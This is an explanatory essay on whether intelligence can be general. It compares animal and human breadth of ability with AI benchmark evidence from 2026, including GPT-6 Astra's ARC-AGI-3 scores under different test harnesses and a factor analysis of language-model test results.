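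Andrew Whiten, another of the review's commentators, saw a puzzle here, because learning from others often saves an animal from having to think. Most wild chimpanzees never invent a way to crack nuts with stones, but experiments show that they can learn it by watching. Children even copy steps that obviously do nothing. Burkart and colleagues can answer that copying still requires practice, but practising a known method is very different from reasoning about a new problem.

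Culture makes humans as a group far more versatile than any one person. Sternberg describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who had learned from their community how to find their way between villages across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks. Their teachers, who had learned other skills in their own community, could not do this, yet they considered the children stupid for doing badly at school.

Intelligence can be of little use without local knowledge. In the 1840s, all 129 men of John Franklin's last expedition died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit families lived by hunting. There were probably too many of them to live off the land, but they also lacked skills that the Inuit had built up over generations. The range of things people can do depends both on their own ability to learn and on having someone to learn from.

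### Limits that come from having a body

Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI systems to face the same pressure to specialise as organisms, because people will abandon models that cost too much or do a job badly. Cost does matter for machines, but they can use far more energy than a brain can. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and for most of history people had to hunt or gather the food to power it. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

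Machines also don't have to support themselves while they develop. Every human ancestor had to survive long enough to reproduce, so no lineage could spend a million years developing an ability that would be useful only at the end. Engineers can keep working on a machine that isn't useful yet. They can also quickly copy what one machine has learned to another, whereas every child has to learn to speak from the beginning. A machine could therefore acquire a combination of abilities that would never have helped an animal enough to justify the resources it required.

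The breadth of human ability doesn't guarantee that any particular kind of machine can match it. People learn with the help of inborn preferences, years of handling objects and adults who correct their mistakes. A machine might need substitutes for all of these, or it might learn in a way no animal does. Comparisons between species can't show which is true, because all the species tested so far are products of evolution.

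If intelligence is the ability to survive, as Bruiger holds, animals are the natural guide to what intelligence can be. On other definitions, they show only which abilities brought particular ancestors more benefit than burden. Computers share the limit that the diagonal argument proves for brains, but they are not limited by how much food a mother can find for her infant.

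## What tests of AI systems show about breadth

AI systems can combine abilities in ways that no animal does, so they are a good check on whether range, level and resemblance to humans have to go together. By late 2026 the leading systems had long records of test results, but people interpreted the results very differently.

### An arrival without a definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips were used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*,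 2026).

The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, replied within a week in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, or said how much evidence would be enough. It then compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. In one, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and in another it must do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. No test is generally accepted, and for some the Society could list only results from earlier GPT models.

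The Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. OpenAI had just published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The discovery is therefore evidence about OpenAI's research but doesn't count towards Astra's own range of abilities.

Astra's scores vary widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. AGI Society reports a score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These percentages don't share a scale, so they don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work. But very few people could solve any of the mathematics problems, and those who could would rarely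 have trouble using a spreadsheet.

### Games with no instructions

The best-known evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that François Chollet started. Each task is a small computer game. At every step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

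The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100 percent means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

A typical person would score much less than 100, because anyone who gives up on a level loses points but has no effect on its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Humans can solve all the games in the sense that some people solved each one, but this doesn't show how well one person would do on all of them.

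When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50 percent, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1 percent when ARC Prize studied 160 of their games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on the same standard setup. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

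Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where things were, which control moved which part and what to do next. Richens and colleagues had proved that an agent competent at enough long goals must have learned how its environment works. In Astra's case, people can read some of that knowledge in the notes. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this, having argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

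Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another. The three ARC-AGI tests are all supposed to measure how well a system copes with novelty. In the first two, the system sees a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and has to solve a new one. The third uses interactive games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model Inkling 2 Small at 96.5 percent on the first test and 81.7 percent on the second, but only 2.55 percent on the third.

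### One model, two scores

Some models' scores depend heavily on the software that connects them to the games:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup used for Astra also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long.

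OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize answered that it uses one setup for all official scores so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since begun to publish both kinds of score.

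Sol scored 38.3 percent with the same two kinds of help, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9 percent must come from improvements in the model. The Next Web's sceptical headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" means the surrounding software), is therefore only half right.

Users can choose how much Astra reasons before it acts. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on this choice. With the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, even with the extra reasoning switched off. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it was less good at passing on everything it needed in notes to itself. Its lower scores with the standard setup therefore seem to reflect a problem with memory rather than reasoning.

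Other setups give a model more than memory. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Without changing the models, Zeng and colleagues got 99 percent on the public games with two Claude models and 95 percent with Sol. They raised the scores a little by rerunning the low-scoring games and keeping the better result. More importantly, people had told the models how to approach the task. By Chollet's reasoning about chess programs, part of the credit for such a score belongs to the people who designed the method.

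A model can make its own tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, an aid the human testers didn't have, the model built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the guards would walk.

An ability also doesn't have to come from one main source. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on a public leaderboard in nine hours, using an openly available model on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training. It would be hard to say which part of that system can play the games, just as it is hard to say whether a surveyor's ability to measure a mountain is in the head or the instruments. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person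 who may not write anything down. It is reasonable to test either the model or the whole system, but anyone making a claim about an ability has to specify which one they mean.

### Different standards, different verdicts

Whether Astra meets a human-level standard depends on how many human abilities it has to match. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took the standard to be all of them. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that he was confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and colleagues set a lower standard, almost all cognitive tasks, and had already judged that weaker models met it. The standard in OpenAI's charter is most economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores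 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

Some people who know the term AGI best apply it to breadth alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when machines gained language, because people could then ask them for an open-ended set of things. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

ARC Prize uses a learning standard, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Within the games and with the adapted setup, Astra meets the efficiency requirement, since it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But that measure counts only actions in the game and leaves out everything a model absorbed in training, which Chollet's formula would count against it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a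 truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better despite having read far less.

On some accounts of intelligence, including Pei Wang's, resources matter too. Astra's run at 99.9 percent cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

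No score on such a test could show that a model is competent at every goal. Each game has one goal, which its designer chose. To test discretionary goals, an examiner could ask a model to lose as slowly as possible, or to make the player's piece trace a square. Even if the model succeeded at thousands of these goals, others would remain untested, and the diagonal argument shows how to build a game at which Astra could do no better than chance.

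### A common factor among language models

Finding out whether abilities tend to rise together requires comparing many models, as psychologists compare many people. Krakauer treated 39 language models as if they had all taken one intelligence test made up of 14 existing AI tests. The models date from 2019 to 2025 and include GPT-2, GPT-5 and models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because few developers run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones.

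The test scores showed a common factor. Eight of the tests had enough scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in those results, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in people.

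Much of this could arise because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. In a school with pupils of all ages, vocabulary and running speed would likewise be correlated, because older children do better at both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77 percent.

He then compared models released close together. The factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation on the five tests among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that the companies had all been training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but it rests on only fourteen models. The paper's lowest figure, 64 percent, comes from only four models on four tests. His statistical checks confirmed one common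 factor in both periods, but never a second.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, in which being stronger in one area makes a model weaker in another. After he subtracted the factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. When a model's average is subtracted from each of its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one test requires low ones elsewhere. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation is exactly −0.25, even if no ability interferes with any other.

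Scores in competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores in science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. This suggests two clusters of related abilities.

A strong common factor is also little evidence of range. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so this method cannot detect a weakness that all models share. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new memories, and adding that test to Krakauer's data for those two models would not have changed his result. His five main tests are also all made up of written questions with checkable answers.

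### Puzzle scores and ordinary work

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that AI models' rankings on the first two ARC-AGI tests, which test abstract reasoning, differed considerably from their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. High ARC scores also did not reliably go with success at more practical tasks, such as answering questions and extracting information from text. If tests of abstract reasoning measured a general ability, models that did well on them should tend to do well at everyday tasks.

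This is a good reason not to choose a model for office work by its puzzle scores, but it is weaker evidence that the puzzles measure nothing general. Voters may prefer an answer for its style, and a model can do well at familiar tasks because it was trained on them, without being quick to learn new ones. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring a model's average performance across a range of tasks instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They imagine three engineers, each building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports. Another trains it only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and doesn't find one. The example illustrates their view but can't support it, because they decided in advance that no such shared ability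 would be enough. Real sports do have some abilities in common, such as balance and stamina.

Their average also requires someone to decide how much each task counts, as Goertzel's formula does. They use spread as a second measure of generality. The two measures can give different results, as in the mathematics test, where Ana and Ben had the same average but different spreads.

### What uneven abilities rule out

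Hendrycks and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "jagged". This unevenness, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, is a strong objection to assuming that a system that is very good at something difficult can also do a wide range of easier things.

A broad range of abilities doesn't require a humanlike mind either. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much broader set of abilities. Musser notes that humans are different, since people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, yet they handle a great variety of requests.

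Uneven performance doesn't show that such systems are just collections of narrow skills. People are uneven too, and a system with gaps can still have a wider range than one without them. A doctor who can't swim, for example, has a wider range than a pocket calculator. Gaps can also close quickly, since scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from under 1 percent to over 80 percent in less than nine months.

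Astra set records in science, programming and computer use, according to OpenAI, so its breadth has not kept it from reaching a high level in several areas at once. Goldfeder and colleagues might still see its gaps as support for their view that specialists do better. A fair test of that view would compare Astra with specialist systems that had the same computing power and data. This could show how much performance a system loses by being broad, but not whether human intelligence is general, because people would have to choose the specialities.
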